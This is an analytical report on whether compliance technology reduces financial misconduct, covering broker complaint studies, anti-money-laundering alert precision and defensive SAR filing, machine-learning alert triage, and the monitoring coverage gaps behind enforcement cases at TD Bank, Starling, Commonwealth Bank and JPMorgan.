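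The COVID-19 pandemic provided another test, because from the second quarter of 2020 most brokers' employees worked from home, where supervisors could not overhear them. Brokers that had scored higher on the technology index in 2017 became less likely than the others to receive a complaint. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a quarterly chance of a complaint about 0.7 percentage points lower, against an average of 6.7%. Complaints rose with local COVID-19 cases, and better technology offset more than half of that rise.

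But these brokers had good technology in 2017 by choice, so the pandemic test has the self-selection problem that the rule was supposed to avoid. The test also assumes that working from home makes misconduct harder to control, but other researchers have found signs of the opposite. *Work from home and the risk of securities misconduct* (2023) used a bank's internal data and found fewer misconduct alerts about securities traders who worked from home. *Fraud at a Distance?* reports large declines in financial misconduct after 2020 at firms better able to operate remotely, and the declines were larger where internal controls were effective. If distance itself disrupts collusion, brokers with good technology may have done well because they could send more people home.

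### Complaints about fraud and theft did not fall

The researchers also looked separately at complaints that contained words such as "fraud", "forge", "embezzle", "stole" or "unauthorized". They expected stricter auditing to reduce these complaints most, because auditors would pay particular attention to such conduct. They found no change in these complaints (the estimate is an increase of 0.06 points), while the chance of other complaints fell by 4.7 points.

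The researchers treat this result as evidence against the auditor explanation. It is also bad news for a buyer worried about theft, and it reflects poorly on the rule, which the SEC adopted after brokers had lost or stolen customers' money. One possible reason for the result is that monitoring software can more easily catch an employee who recommends unsuitable funds, because that leaves a trail of ordinary emails and trades. An employee who forges a signature takes care to keep it out of the firm's records.

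However, the evidence for "no change" is weak. Only 3.3% of brokers had a complaint of this kind in an average year. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 2.5 points to a rise of 2.6, so the data can't rule out a large improvement or deterioration. The word list also covers more than theft. It includes "churn", which means trading excessively in a customer's account to earn commissions.

The rule was mainly meant to prevent customers from losing assets when a broker fails or misappropriates them. The study doesn't examine these losses, as Texas McCombs points out. Even if it had, four years of data after the rule would have been unlikely to show an effect, because the country has perhaps 170 carrying brokers and few fail in any year.

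### The cost to small brokers

IT budgets rose by 29% at small brokers, which the study defines as the 90% of firms with the fewest employees. They rose by 4% at the largest 10%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Profits at small brokers fell by an amount equal to about 21% of their pre-rule capital, although that estimate is only marginally significant. Profits at large brokers hardly changed. Brokers with weak technology before the rule lost about twice as much as those with strong technology. A data system costs far more per employee at a broker with 15 employees than at one with 5,000.

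For small brokers, the extra IT spending was more than ten times the damages they avoided through fewer complaints. The researchers call this calculation a simple exercise, and it leaves out lost reputation. It may also understate the savings. They assumed "a 5% complaint decline", based on the estimate of 4.4 percentage points, but a drop of that size cuts the yearly chance of a complaint by about a fifth. If they reduced average damages by only 5%, the true savings would be roughly four times as large. The ratio would then be closer to three to one, and small brokers would still have lost money.

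For a small broker considering the same tools, that ratio means that the savings from fewer complaints will not cover the cost of the system. A regulator would also count effects that the broker's accounts leave out, including losses to customers who never complained and any reduction in the risk that a broker fails while holding customers' money, but nobody has measured either of these.

Costs of this kind favour large firms. The researchers measured market concentration in each US county with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares, using number of employees to measure market share. The index runs from near 0 to 10,000, and four equal firms would score 2,500. Among carrying brokers, it rose by about 290 points more in counties where these brokers employed an above-median share of the industry's staff than in other counties, against an average of about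 3,470. The number of carrying brokers in those counties fell by about 7% relative to other counties. Concentration among the other brokers did not change, which makes a general trend towards mergers an unlikely explanation.

Part of the increase came from takeovers. In 2014 the yearly chance of making an acquisition doubled among larger carrying brokers that already had good technology, while small ones made no more acquisitions than before. Employees also left other brokers for carrying brokers at a higher rate, and the rise was equal to 23% of the average rate of moves between any two firms. It is unclear whether customers gained or lost. A large broker may supervise its staff better, but if it doesn't, customers have fewer other brokers to choose from.

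Evidence from banks is similar. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites earlier work which found that strict US rules against money laundering moved lending from smaller banks to larger ones. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of regtech research, warns that small institutions may lack the money and skills to adopt the tools. The pattern also appears outside compliance. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) estimates that adopting generative AI lowered return on equity by 5.2 points at the smallest quarter of US banks and by 1.3 points at larger ones.

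### Other studies

There appears to be no other causal study of how compliance technology affects misconduct inside financial firms. *Impact of RegTech on compliance risk due to financial misconduct*, a review of the evidence for US banking, found that regtech reduces misconduct, but it is based on only ten articles of mixed types. The most similar studies are either from outside finance or about technology in general.

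Heese and Pacelli (2023), in *Does Information Technology Reduce Corporate Misconduct?*, studied enterprise resource planning (ERP) software in other industries. They followed 5,733 US factories, warehouses, shops and other sites from 2005 to 2017. Companies usually install the software at one site after another, so the researchers could compare sites within the same company and control for anything that affected the whole company. After a site got the software, federal agencies recorded about 1.1% fewer violations there, and penalties fell by about 17%. The violations were mostly of safety, labour and environmental rules.

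Their results support the brokerage study's account of the mechanism. The reductions in violations were concentrated at sites that installed analytics software along with the basic system, and in counties whose populations are more open to new technology. Data did little unless managers had a way to use it and staff cooperated. But the study measures recorded violations, so it can't fully separate better conduct from tidier records that gave inspectors less to find. Heese and Pacelli also became more cautious about cause. They wrote in the 2023 draft that the software "reduces" violations, but in the published version (2025) they wrote that adoption is "associated with" reductions.

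Research on large US banks is less encouraging. Mihov and McLemore (2025), in *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?*, measured a bank's investment in AI by the share of its employees with AI skills. They estimate that 10% more investment is associated with 4% higher operational losses, mainly from external fraud, problems with customers and system failures. Frame, McLemore and Mihov (2024), in *Financial Innovation and Risk*, found a similar link between financial patents and losses. In both studies, the link was stronger at banks with weak risk management. However, *The role of banks’ digital transformation in operational risk management* reports that digital transformation reduced operational risk at Chinese banks.

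None of these three bank studies isolates the effect of compliance software. A bank's AI specialists may work on trading or marketing, and a bank with a lot of fraud has good reason to hire more specialists, which would produce the same correlation. Still, the US results make it harder to assume that more technology of any kind means fewer losses.

Fracassi and colleagues studied rules against money laundering, not compliance tools. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in this area, evaluates countries on a schedule it fixes years ahead, and countries tighten their rules when their turn comes. Detected cases of money laundering rose by 31% in countries under evaluation compared with others. The crimes that generate the money, such as drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud, showed no measurable change over the next four years. The researchers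 warn against concluding that the rules don't work, because crime data are noisy and four years may be too short to see an effect.

### What to ask about a claimed fall in misconduct

If a vendor tells a lender that its AI governance platform "cut misconduct by 20%", the lender should ask for the rates before and after, since the claim could mean a fall from 50% to 30% or from 5% to 4%. The lender should also ask who recorded the incidents. Complaints that customers filed with an outside body are better evidence than violations that the platform itself counted, though the lender would still need to know whether the platform changed how customers complain.

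The vendor should then break the figure down by type of incident. At the brokerage firms, the overall figure fell, but there was no measurable change in complaints about fraud and theft. If the lender is buying the platform to prevent discrimination, fewer complaints about slow replies are of little use to it.

Finally, the lender should ask which firms the vendor used for comparison. The most useful comparison would be with firms that faced the same rule but spent the same amount on more supervisors instead of software. No one has published that comparison for brokers, so hiring supervisors might have reduced complaints just as much.

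## Checking what happens to the alerts: money-laundering monitoring in banks

The brokerage study used complaints from customers who felt cheated by their brokers to measure misconduct. That method doesn't work for money laundering, because customers who launder money through a bank have no reason to complain. To judge a bank's monitoring software, an outsider has to find out how many of its alerts lead to a report, how many of those reports investigators use, and how often that use leads to an arrest or a seizure.

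### From an alert to an investigator

In *Combating Money Laundering and Other Forms of Illicit Finance*, Baer (2018) described to the US Senate, on behalf of large banks, how banks handle alerts. Almost all banks buy their alert rules from a handful of vendors. An analyst who closes an alert often has to write an explanation for examiners. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, which keeps the reports in a database. In the early years, someone in law enforcement read every SAR. According to Baer, investigators now generally read one only if the bank flags it or a word search links it to a case they already have.

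The best public count of what happens to the alerts comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute's survey of 19 large US banks about their work in 2017. Those banks spent about $2.4 billion and employed more than 14,000 people to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act.

| Stage | Number in 2017 | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that the banks reviewed | About 16 million | 100% |
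| SARs that they filed | About 640,000 | 4% |
| SARs that drew a follow-up inquiry (estimate) | About 25,600 | 0.16% |

Among banks that record when investigators contact them about a SAR, a median of 4% of SARs led to contact. The last row applies that rate to all 640,000 SARs, which suggests that very roughly one alert in 600 led an investigator to contact the bank.

That ratio is uncertain, and it doesn't measure the software's precision. The institute lobbies for lighter reporting rules, and a median across some of the banks may not hold for their combined total. Baer mentions a bank that received follow-up requests on about 7% of its SARs, which would make the ratio closer to one in 350. Alerts and SARs also don't match one to one, since several alerts can feed a single SAR and a SAR can begin with a teller's suspicion. Above all, an investigator can find a SAR in FinCEN's database and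 use it without calling the bank, so a SAR that drew no inquiry may still have described a real crime. Some of the inquiries may also have led nowhere.

Completing a SAR also took banks an average of 21.41 hours, ten times FinCEN's estimate, in a later survey by the same institute (described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*).

### Why most alerts are false

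Even a good detector raises mostly false alerts when it looks for something rare. Take a bank with 1 million customers, 100 of whom launder money. Its software flags 80% of the launderers and 1% of everyone else. The bank gets 80 true alerts and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so the precision is 0.8%. The general formula is:

precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

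Prevalence is the share of customers who launder money, here 0.01%. The table applies the formula to the same bank with better software.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 80 | About 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 80% | 0.008% | 80 | About 80 | 50% |

Cutting the false-positive rate by 90% raises precision ninefold, while catching every launderer barely raises it. Precision is also low in real systems. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites estimates that 95–98% of the alerts from banks' rules are false.

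Low precision can be acceptable. If an analyst needs half an hour for each of the 10,079 alerts in the first row, finding 80 launderers takes about 5,000 hours, or two and a half full-time jobs. That is probably worthwhile, unless the analysts can't keep up or stop looking carefully, or the bank closes the accounts of innocent customers to be safe.

The way banks measure precision can also be misleading. A bank seldom learns whether a customer was laundering money, so it usually counts an alert as true if its own investigators found the activity suspicious. A bank that files reports on weak suspicion will therefore seem to have accurate software.

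### Why banks file when in doubt

Banks have good reason to file SARs on weak suspicion. Regulators punish them for failing to report, but Baer knew of no bank sanctioned for filing spurious reports. The industry calls reporting mainly for self-protection "defensive filing."

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, worked out where this can lead. In his model, a bank monitors a transaction and sees an imperfect warning sign. It can report the transaction to the government, which uses the reports to decide what to investigate. The bank pays a fine only if the government proves laundering that the bank did not report. The bank will therefore report even a transaction that looks innocent when

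*F* × *p* × *d* > *c*

Here *F* is the fine, *p* is the chance that an innocent-looking transaction is laundering after all, *d* is the chance that the government uncovers it without a report, and *c* is the cost of reporting. If *p* is 0.1%, *d* is 5% and a report costs $1,000, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds $20 million. (Real fines punish years of failures, not single transactions, so these numbers are only an illustration.)

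Once a bank reports everything, its reports no longer help the government choose what to investigate. In the model, as the fine increases, prosecutions rise at first and then fall back to what they would be if banks reported nothing. Takáts recommends lower fines, or a fee for each report so that banks pay for the government attention they use.

He found some support in US data. Fines and reports rose steeply from 1996, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the data cover one country over eight years, and the attacks of September 2001 changed investigators' priorities partway through.

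Italy allows a better test because its financial intelligence unit rates the risk of each report it receives from banks. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with similar banks that they did not inspect. Inspected banks then filed about 18% more reports. High-risk and low-risk reports increased about equally, whereas the extra reports should have been mostly low-risk if the banks had been filing needless ones. Nearly all of the effect came from inspections that ended in a reprimand or stronger action. Supervisors don't choose banks at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the comparison didn't account for.

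Gara and colleagues also had the banks' own risk ratings. After an inspection, banks labelled a larger share of their reports high-risk, but the share that the intelligence unit rated high-risk did not change measurably. Anyone relying on the banks' ratings would have concluded that the average report had improved.

*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) used Italian data from 2009 to 2012, just after Italy had asked banks to rely more on their own judgement, partly to reduce useless reports. The researchers found that false reports had probably increased instead. They also concluded that banks missed fewer real cases, but they inferred this from a theoretical model because nobody can observe missed cases. The other Italian study was less gloomy, but the two are compatible, since banks may already have been over-reporting when an inspection led them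 to file more good and bad reports in the same proportion.

US regulators have tried to ease the pressure on banks. In October 2025 FinCEN told them that cash activity near the $10,000 threshold does not by itself require a SAR, and that they need not document a decision not to file. Court (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, testified for the Bank Policy Institute that the guidance would help only if bank examiners followed it. He described a bank that law enforcement praised for its investigations while examiners criticised how it documented them. He pointed out that examiners may not know how investigators use SARs, so they can judge only the process. FinCEN's 2026 proposed rule is meant to change what examiners look for. Meanwhile, banks can see that failing to report can lead to large fines. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal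 year 2025, when TD Bank was among the firms it fined.

### Whether reviewers stop paying attention

If a bank's alerts double and its staff stays the same size, reviewers have half as much time for each alert. The bank can fix this by hiring more reviewers. But even reviewers with enough time may become careless because nearly every alert they see turns out to be harmless. Hiring would not fix this alert fatigue, since new recruits would see the same share of false alerts.

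Nobody appears to have measured alert fatigue directly in bank reviewers. *The anti money laundering risk assessment* compared the judgements of anti-money-laundering experts and novices. Both groups were overconfident and preferred false positives to missed cases, and the novices got slightly more answers right. Experience evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement, but the researchers tested for bias, not whether reviewers become less careful after months of false alerts.

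Research on medical images is more relevant, although the task is different. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) asked people to search mammograms for cancers and varied how often cancers appeared. Participants missed a larger share of cancers when they were rare. Computer prompts helped when they were correct, but participants missed many cancers when the prompts were wrong.

Bank analysts might behave the same way, or their preference for false positives might prevent this. A bank could test this by giving two groups of analysts the same number of alerts and the same amount of time, and planting known laundering cases so that they make up 2% of one group's alerts and 20% of the other's. If the group with fewer planted cases missed a larger share of them, the number of alerts could not explain the difference.

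### What investigators do with the reports

Investigators mostly use the reports without making follow-up calls to banks, and the government's figures show much more use than those calls do. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and officials searched the database of filings more than 63.9 million times. In 88.6% of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in 2025, the main subject had at least one related filing. But only 11.7% of their cases began with a filing. Nine in ten of those began with a SAR, so SARs led to roughly 10% of the cases.

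Investigators can consult a report in a case that would have gone ahead without it. Suppose a tax evader's former business partner tips off the IRS. An agent searches the database, finds a SAR from two years earlier and adds it to the file. The case now counts towards the 88.6%, although the SAR did not start it. Some matches are almost automatic because the filings include reports on large cash deposits. A search for the owner of a busy restaurant will probably find a report whether or not the owner is a criminal.

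The 11.7%, by contrast, leaves out reports that helped with cases already under way. Such a report can lead an agent to an account that nobody knew about and turn a hopeless case into a conviction. A more useful figure would be the share of cases that would have failed, or taken much longer, without the filings. That share lies between the two percentages or below both, since some of the cases that began with a filing might have begun anyway.

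Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, argues for abolishing the Bank Secrecy Act because, by his estimate, filings of all kinds started only about 275 IRS investigations in 2025. He misread FinCEN's percentages. Applying the correct ones to his own guess of 2,631 investigations gives about 308, of which suspicious activity reports (SARs) would account for 275. Both figures cover only one agency, while hundreds have access to the database. The FBI, for example, linked 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime to SARs or cash reports, though FinCEN doesn't say how many the reports started. Anthony also argues that if reports mostly help after an investigation has begun, investigators could get a warrant for the same records. But an agent has to know which bank holds the account before asking a judge for its records.

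The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has come closer to measuring what would happen without the reports, although its survey covered those that banks file on cash transactions above $10,000, not suspicious activity reports (SARs). *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) estimates that 91% of law enforcement agencies considered the cash reports important to their work. But about 90% could have used SARs instead, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency.

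Investigators don't open most cash reports. Banks and other firms filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement accessed about 5.4% through FinCEN's portal in that period. When GAO also counted access through several large agencies' internal systems, it found that during 2023 investigators accessed fewer than 3% of those reports.

Access is a crude measure of use, because an agent can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, or read the important details on a results page without opening the report. Agencies accessed 52% of the reports that named more than 50 people or businesses, compared with 2.3% of all reports, perhaps only because a long list of names matches more searches. Some investigators told GAO that large reports combining unrelated people were no help. Automation seems to have increased filings, particularly those that add up several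 transactions, according to three bank and credit union representatives.

The reporting rule may do some good even when nobody opens the reports. Officials told GAO that the rule pushes criminals into structuring, which gives banks something suspicious to notice. If so, a count of opened reports won't measure all of the rule's benefit.

Banks get little help working out which of their reports matter. American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says* describes an earlier GAO audit, from 2022, which found that agencies largely do not record how they use filings or how the filings affect cases. FinCEN therefore can't give banks full feedback, and banks can't tune their software towards the reports that help. In the later survey on cash reports, only 13% of agencies tracked how they used the reports. Of the 23 that explained how they tracked this, two tracked anything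 related to outcomes.

GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that the government also lacks comprehensive data on the results of money-laundering investigations across agencies. The Justice Department assigned a drug task-force programme to improve the data, then shut the programme down in July 2025. FinCEN relies partly on user surveys, but only 2–10% of users responded to those from 2018 to 2022. In 2025, 91% of respondents said the data was valuable, but FinCEN warns in a footnote that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results.

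Without such data, nobody can give a sound estimate of the share of criminal money that the authorities seize, though a rough calculation is possible. FinCEN reports that IRS cases with a related filing led to average seizures of $799 million, apparently per year, in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Takáts cites an estimate that US criminal earnings, excluding tax evasion, came to 2.3% of GDP in 2000. The same share today would be about $700 billion, and the seizures are about 0.1% of that. But the earnings estimate is 25 years old, the IRS cases include tax evasion, and the $799 million leaves out seizures by other agencies. Even an accurate share wouldn't show how much of the money agents would have seized without the banks' alerts.

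FinCEN can count recovered money when a victim reports a theft. Under its Rapid Response Program, which helps victims of online fraud, people and businesses reported $362.6 million in losses in fiscal year 2025. FinCEN's foreign partners froze half of that money, and victims got back $95.5 million. These cases start with a victim's report, though, not with a bank's monitoring software.

### Whether machine learning finds more crime

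Some banks use machine learning to sort the alerts their rules raise. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization* tested such a model on a real bank's data and removed 80% of the false alerts while keeping more than 90% of the true ones. If the rules raise 50 true alerts and 950 false ones, the model would leave about 45 true and 190 false, and the share of alerts that are true would rise from 5% to about 19%. Nobody would look at the other five true alerts. The model also can't find launderers the rules missed.

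At the bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), the model closes some alerts before investigators see them. A bank that does this should have people review a random sample of the closed alerts. Otherwise it will have no way to notice when the model starts closing the wrong ones.

HSBC replaced its rules with a model it built with Google. In *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, HSBC claims to find two to four times as much financial crime as before, with 60% fewer false-positive cases. Google Cloud instead reports that the total number of alerts fell by 60%. If alerts fell by 60% while true cases doubled, precision rose fivefold (2 / 0.4), for example from 4% to 20%.

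That would be a large improvement, but it depends on what HSBC counts as financial crime. *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025) quotes the bank's head of financial crime risk models as saying that the bank had found "more than twice the number of SARs". A SAR records a suspicion, and HSBC's own staff decide whether to file it. They may be detecting more crime or filing more readily. HSBC does not report how many of the additional SARs were used by investigators.

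*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by employees of OCBC, a bank in Singapore, describes a model that looks for money mules, people whose bank accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Analysts confirmed 61% of 211 monthly alerts under the old rules and 89% of 302 with the model. Confirmed cases roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33.

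The model scored 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which the analysts could investigate about 100. If 89 of those 100 were money mules, the model wrongly flagged only 11 of roughly 25,000 other cases, a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. It kept the rate this low partly by passing on only the highest-scoring cases. In tests on cases that staff had already reviewed, it missed about 18% of the mules. Nobody knows how many it missed among the customers whom no one reviewed.

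The test lasted one month at one bank, and its definition of success is weaker than it looks. The model's inputs include the number of police orders the bank has received about a customer, so the police may already have known about some of the confirmed mules. The analysts also read a language model's explanation of each alert before deciding whether to confirm it. They may have trusted the explanations too much, as the people searching mammograms did with faulty prompts. OCBC could check for this by mixing some ordinary customers into the alerts, with equally confident explanations, and counting how many the analysts confirm as mules.

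Court complains that banks with new monitoring technology often have to keep their old systems running alongside it. Running both is expensive, but it is useful for a limited period because the bank can investigate a sample of the cases that only one system flagged and learn what each system would have missed.

### When software drafts the reports

Language models can also make a SAR less work to write. Butler, in *More SARs, not better ones*, expects AI agents to take cases from screening to a finished report, so that a small team could handle dozens of cases a week instead of a handful. Jim Richards, a former head of anti-money-laundering compliance at Wells Fargo whom Butler interviewed, thinks this will guarantee more SARs but not necessarily better ones. This is one practitioner's forecast, and there was no surge in 2025, when filings rose by almost 8%. But a few large banks could cause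 one, because the largest file more than 500 SARs a day, about as many as a typical community bank files in ten years.

Takáts's model supports the forecast, with a qualification. A bank in the model reports everything once the fine exceeds *c* / (*p* × *d*), so cheaper reports make defensive filing more attractive. If drafting software cuts the cost of a report from $1,000 to $100, the threshold in the earlier example falls from $20 million to $2 million. Better detection raises the threshold. If reports still cost $1,000 but new detection software makes the bank surer that innocent-looking transactions are innocent, so that *p* falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, the threshold rises to $200 million. With both improvements, it stays at $20 million. Whether AI leads to more useless reports may therefore depend on whether banks use it mainly to write reports or to detect laundering.

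A bank would also have to check the drafts. When Zhang and colleagues compared three language models on 20 confirmed alerts, the best scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The models sometimes exaggerated the importance of a warning sign by as much as tenfold. OCBC uses these texts only to brief its analysts, who said the texts saved them effort. But a similar mistake in a SAR could mislead an investigator who has no access to the bank's data.

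A bank could test drafting software by using it for a random half of its SARs. FinCEN can see when someone opens a report through its portal, so it could tell the bank whether investigators opened the two kinds equally often. FinCEN could also ask a few of those investigators whether they learned anything from each report that they could not have found elsewhere, without telling them whether a person or software wrote it.

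## Checking what the tool fails to watch

A bank can count its false alarms because an analyst has to close each one, but it can't count the alerts it misses through a coverage gap, meaning activity that its monitoring tool never examines. The gap creates no extra work for anyone in the bank, and it even improves the figures on the bank's dashboard. A bank that stops monitoring cheques will have fewer alerts, a shorter backlog and lower costs.

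A gap also limits what good detection can achieve. If laundering is spread evenly across a bank's payments, then

share of laundering detected = coverage × detection rate

Here coverage is the share of payments that the tool examines, and the detection rate is the share of laundering it catches among those payments. A tool with a detection rate of 80% that covers a quarter of payments catches 20% of all laundering. A vendor's test on data already in the tool would still show 80%. The share caught may be lower than 20%, because criminals who learn which payments a bank doesn't watch will use those to move their money.

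### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to a conspiracy that included money laundering. As part of the plea, it agreed to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, so the main facts are not in dispute.

The bank's software applied about 40 alert rules to customers' transactions. After about 2011 it did not apply them to domestic automated clearing house payments (the electronic network behind most US payroll deposits), most cheques, transfers between TD accounts or many other types of transaction. Between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, the software did not examine 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which were 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value. The average unexamined transaction was therefore about $1,250, compared with about $5,000 for the rest. From 2008 onwards the bank never systematically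 reviewed whether its exclusions still made sense, although concentrating on larger payments has some logic and the Department of Justice accepts that some of the unexamined transactions were low-risk.

TD didn't keep its alert rules up to date either. From at least 2014 until late 2022, it added no rules, removed at least nine, and made no substantive changes to the rest. In April 2017 it began to offer Zelle, a service for sending money to other people by phone, but its software examined no Zelle payments until March 2020. That August the bank added Zelle to two rules designed for wire transfers. Those rules raised an alert when a personal customer's deposits passed $10,000, or transfers passed $9,000, within five days. But TD capped a personal customer's Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days, so Zelle activity could hardly ever trigger them. In July 2021 executives nevertheless told the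 Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, that TD was doing "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, which was true in the sense that the payments passed through those two rules.

In about 2011 the bank had also switched off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to test them and turn them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. From March 2021 a laundering network posing as a jewellery wholesaler deposited more than $122 million in cash in one TD account. The software raised no alerts about it, though the old cash rule would have raised about 161.

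Much of this neglect saved money. Senior executives expected every department to keep its spending flat from year to year, a policy they called the "flat cost paradigm". TD spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, although the bank's profits rose by about 26%. In 2019 managers postponed work on new rules because it would require new data and "a lot of work effort".

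Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD. The largest, run by Da Ying Sze, accounted for about $474 million. Sze had tried many financial institutions and said that TD had by far the most permissive policies. TD agreed to pay $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case. FinCEN assessed $1.3 billion, its largest penalty against a bank, and appointed a monitor for four years. The OCC's *Consent Order* capped TD's total assets at their September 2024 level, which may eventually cost the bank more than the fines.

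The failure to monitor 92% of transactions only partly explains how the $670 million was laundered. The jewellery network exploited an exclusion by moving its cash on through transfers between TD accounts. But Sze mostly carried cash into branches, where employees saw him, and the bank eventually reported about 70% of his network's suspicious activity. Nobody knows how much crime passed through the 14.6 billion unexamined transactions.

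### Whether the software or the managers failed

A buyer can avoid TD's problems by choosing a better product if the software was at fault, but if TD's managers were at fault, they would probably have neglected a better product too.

One argument against the software is that it was hard to change. In 2021 a consultant found technical barriers to adding new rules, and a manager wrote in a chat that TD had not added any since installing the system because of problems with the installation. Automation also made some records worse. A US bank that reports a large cash transaction must name the person who conducts it. TD's software filled in the account holder's details in advance, and employees often named nobody else. As a result, TD filed 564 reports, covering about $413 million, that did not identify Sze as the person handing over the cash. Employees recognised the crime without any software.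 A back-office employee replied "oh it 100% is" when a colleague asked how Sze's purchases could not be money laundering.

The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, a short summary of the case, calls the exclusions intentional. Staff proposed monitoring clearing house payments after a risk assessment in 2012, and again in 2019 and 2020, without success. Managers could have had people check the excluded payments until the software was ready, but they set up no effective manual check. They also let the team that received branch employees' reports become so short of staff that it told branches to stop sending new ones about certain customers, including Sze's network, unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Sze gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

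The evidence against the managers is stronger, because they knew about the gaps, had proposals for closing them and chose not to pay. But the software made that choice easier to accept, because it kept producing alerts for analysts to work through, and a bank with a busy alert queue appears to be monitoring its customers.

### Starling, Commonwealth Bank and JPMorgan

At three other banks, mistakes played a larger part than thrift.

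Starling is a British bank without branches that grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from July 2017 its software compared customers with only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK sanctions list. A wrong setting had restricted the search to people with UK citizenship or residency. Staff found the fault in January 2023, when a review showed that the software had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months.

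Starling kept no figures on alert volumes and had no record of ever testing the settings. At least one person on the sanctions list had opened an account. When Starling rescreened its 3.5 million active customers, the software raised about 48,000 alerts, roughly one for every 73 customers. At that rate, a bank growing as fast as Starling should have had hundreds of alerts a month, so a simple chart of alert numbers would have exposed the fault.

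The FCA calls the cause a misconfiguration, but in March 2021 it had told Starling that the bank was screening customers only against people known to have links to the UK. Starling had accepted the risk, so somebody there seems to have regarded the narrow search as policy. The FCA fined the bank about £29 million for its sanctions controls and for opening 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

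Commonwealth Bank of Australia accidentally left some large cash deposits out of its automated reporting. Australian banks must report cash transactions of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency. In May 2012 the bank introduced machines that count deposited cash and credit it at once, and its software found the large deposits by searching for two transaction codes. That November, staff introduced a third code for some cash deposits to get rid of an error message in online banking, but nobody added it to the search. The agreed facts attached to Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) show that the bank failed to send 53,506 reports on time over almost three years. The reports covered A$624.7 million, including about A$17.5 million connected with laundering syndicates under police investigation.

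AUSTRAC noticed the problem in August 2015, when it couldn't find reports for two deposits that the bank had mentioned in a separate report of suspicious activity. If the bank hadn't filed that separate report, the fault might have lasted much longer.

A different error left a field blank in the records of 778,370 accounts. The field showed whether an account was personal or commercial, and the alert rules that depended on it did not work as intended. Bank staff found this error themselves in June 2014 but did not restore monitoring of all the accounts until October 2015. The bank agreed to pay A$700 million for these and other failures. Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case* attributes A$125 million of that to the late cash reports and A$100 million to the unmonitored accounts.

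JPMorgan's gap was in its trading surveillance, which looks for manipulation such as spoofing (placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead others). In June 2021, while connecting a new exchange, the bank discovered that its software was missing data from at least 30 trading venues. On one US exchange, the software had missed more than 99% of the order messages from 2014 to 2021, which amounted to billions of messages. *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2024), from the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, attributes the missing data to feeds that the bank had not set up properly. JPMorgan checked some of its data for completeness every quarter, but it exempted data that came directly from exchanges because it assumed that such a "golden source" needed no testing.

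When JPMorgan settled earlier spoofing charges in 2020, it assured the CFTC that its systems monitored trades on more than 40 exchanges. The bank says it didn't know about the gaps in that monitoring at the time, which is plausible. If so, a firm can mislead a regulator about its coverage while believing what it says.

The OCC and the Federal Reserve fined the bank $348 million, and the CFTC added $200 million but credited half of that against the other fines. A spokesperson quoted in InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan fined $348M for falling short on trading surveillance* (2024) said that the bank's review of the missed data had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market. But this is the bank's own finding, and the missed orders came largely from three algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange, so clearing employees doesn't rule out misconduct by those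 firms. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026) reports that the OCC lifted its order in March 2026 without explaining why.

### What causes a gap

| Cause | Example | Check most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope chosen too narrowly | TD left out clearing house payments and most cheques | A coverage figure that goes to the board and the regulator |
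| Data never fed in | JPMorgan did not set up some exchange feeds properly | Comparison with the exchange's own records |
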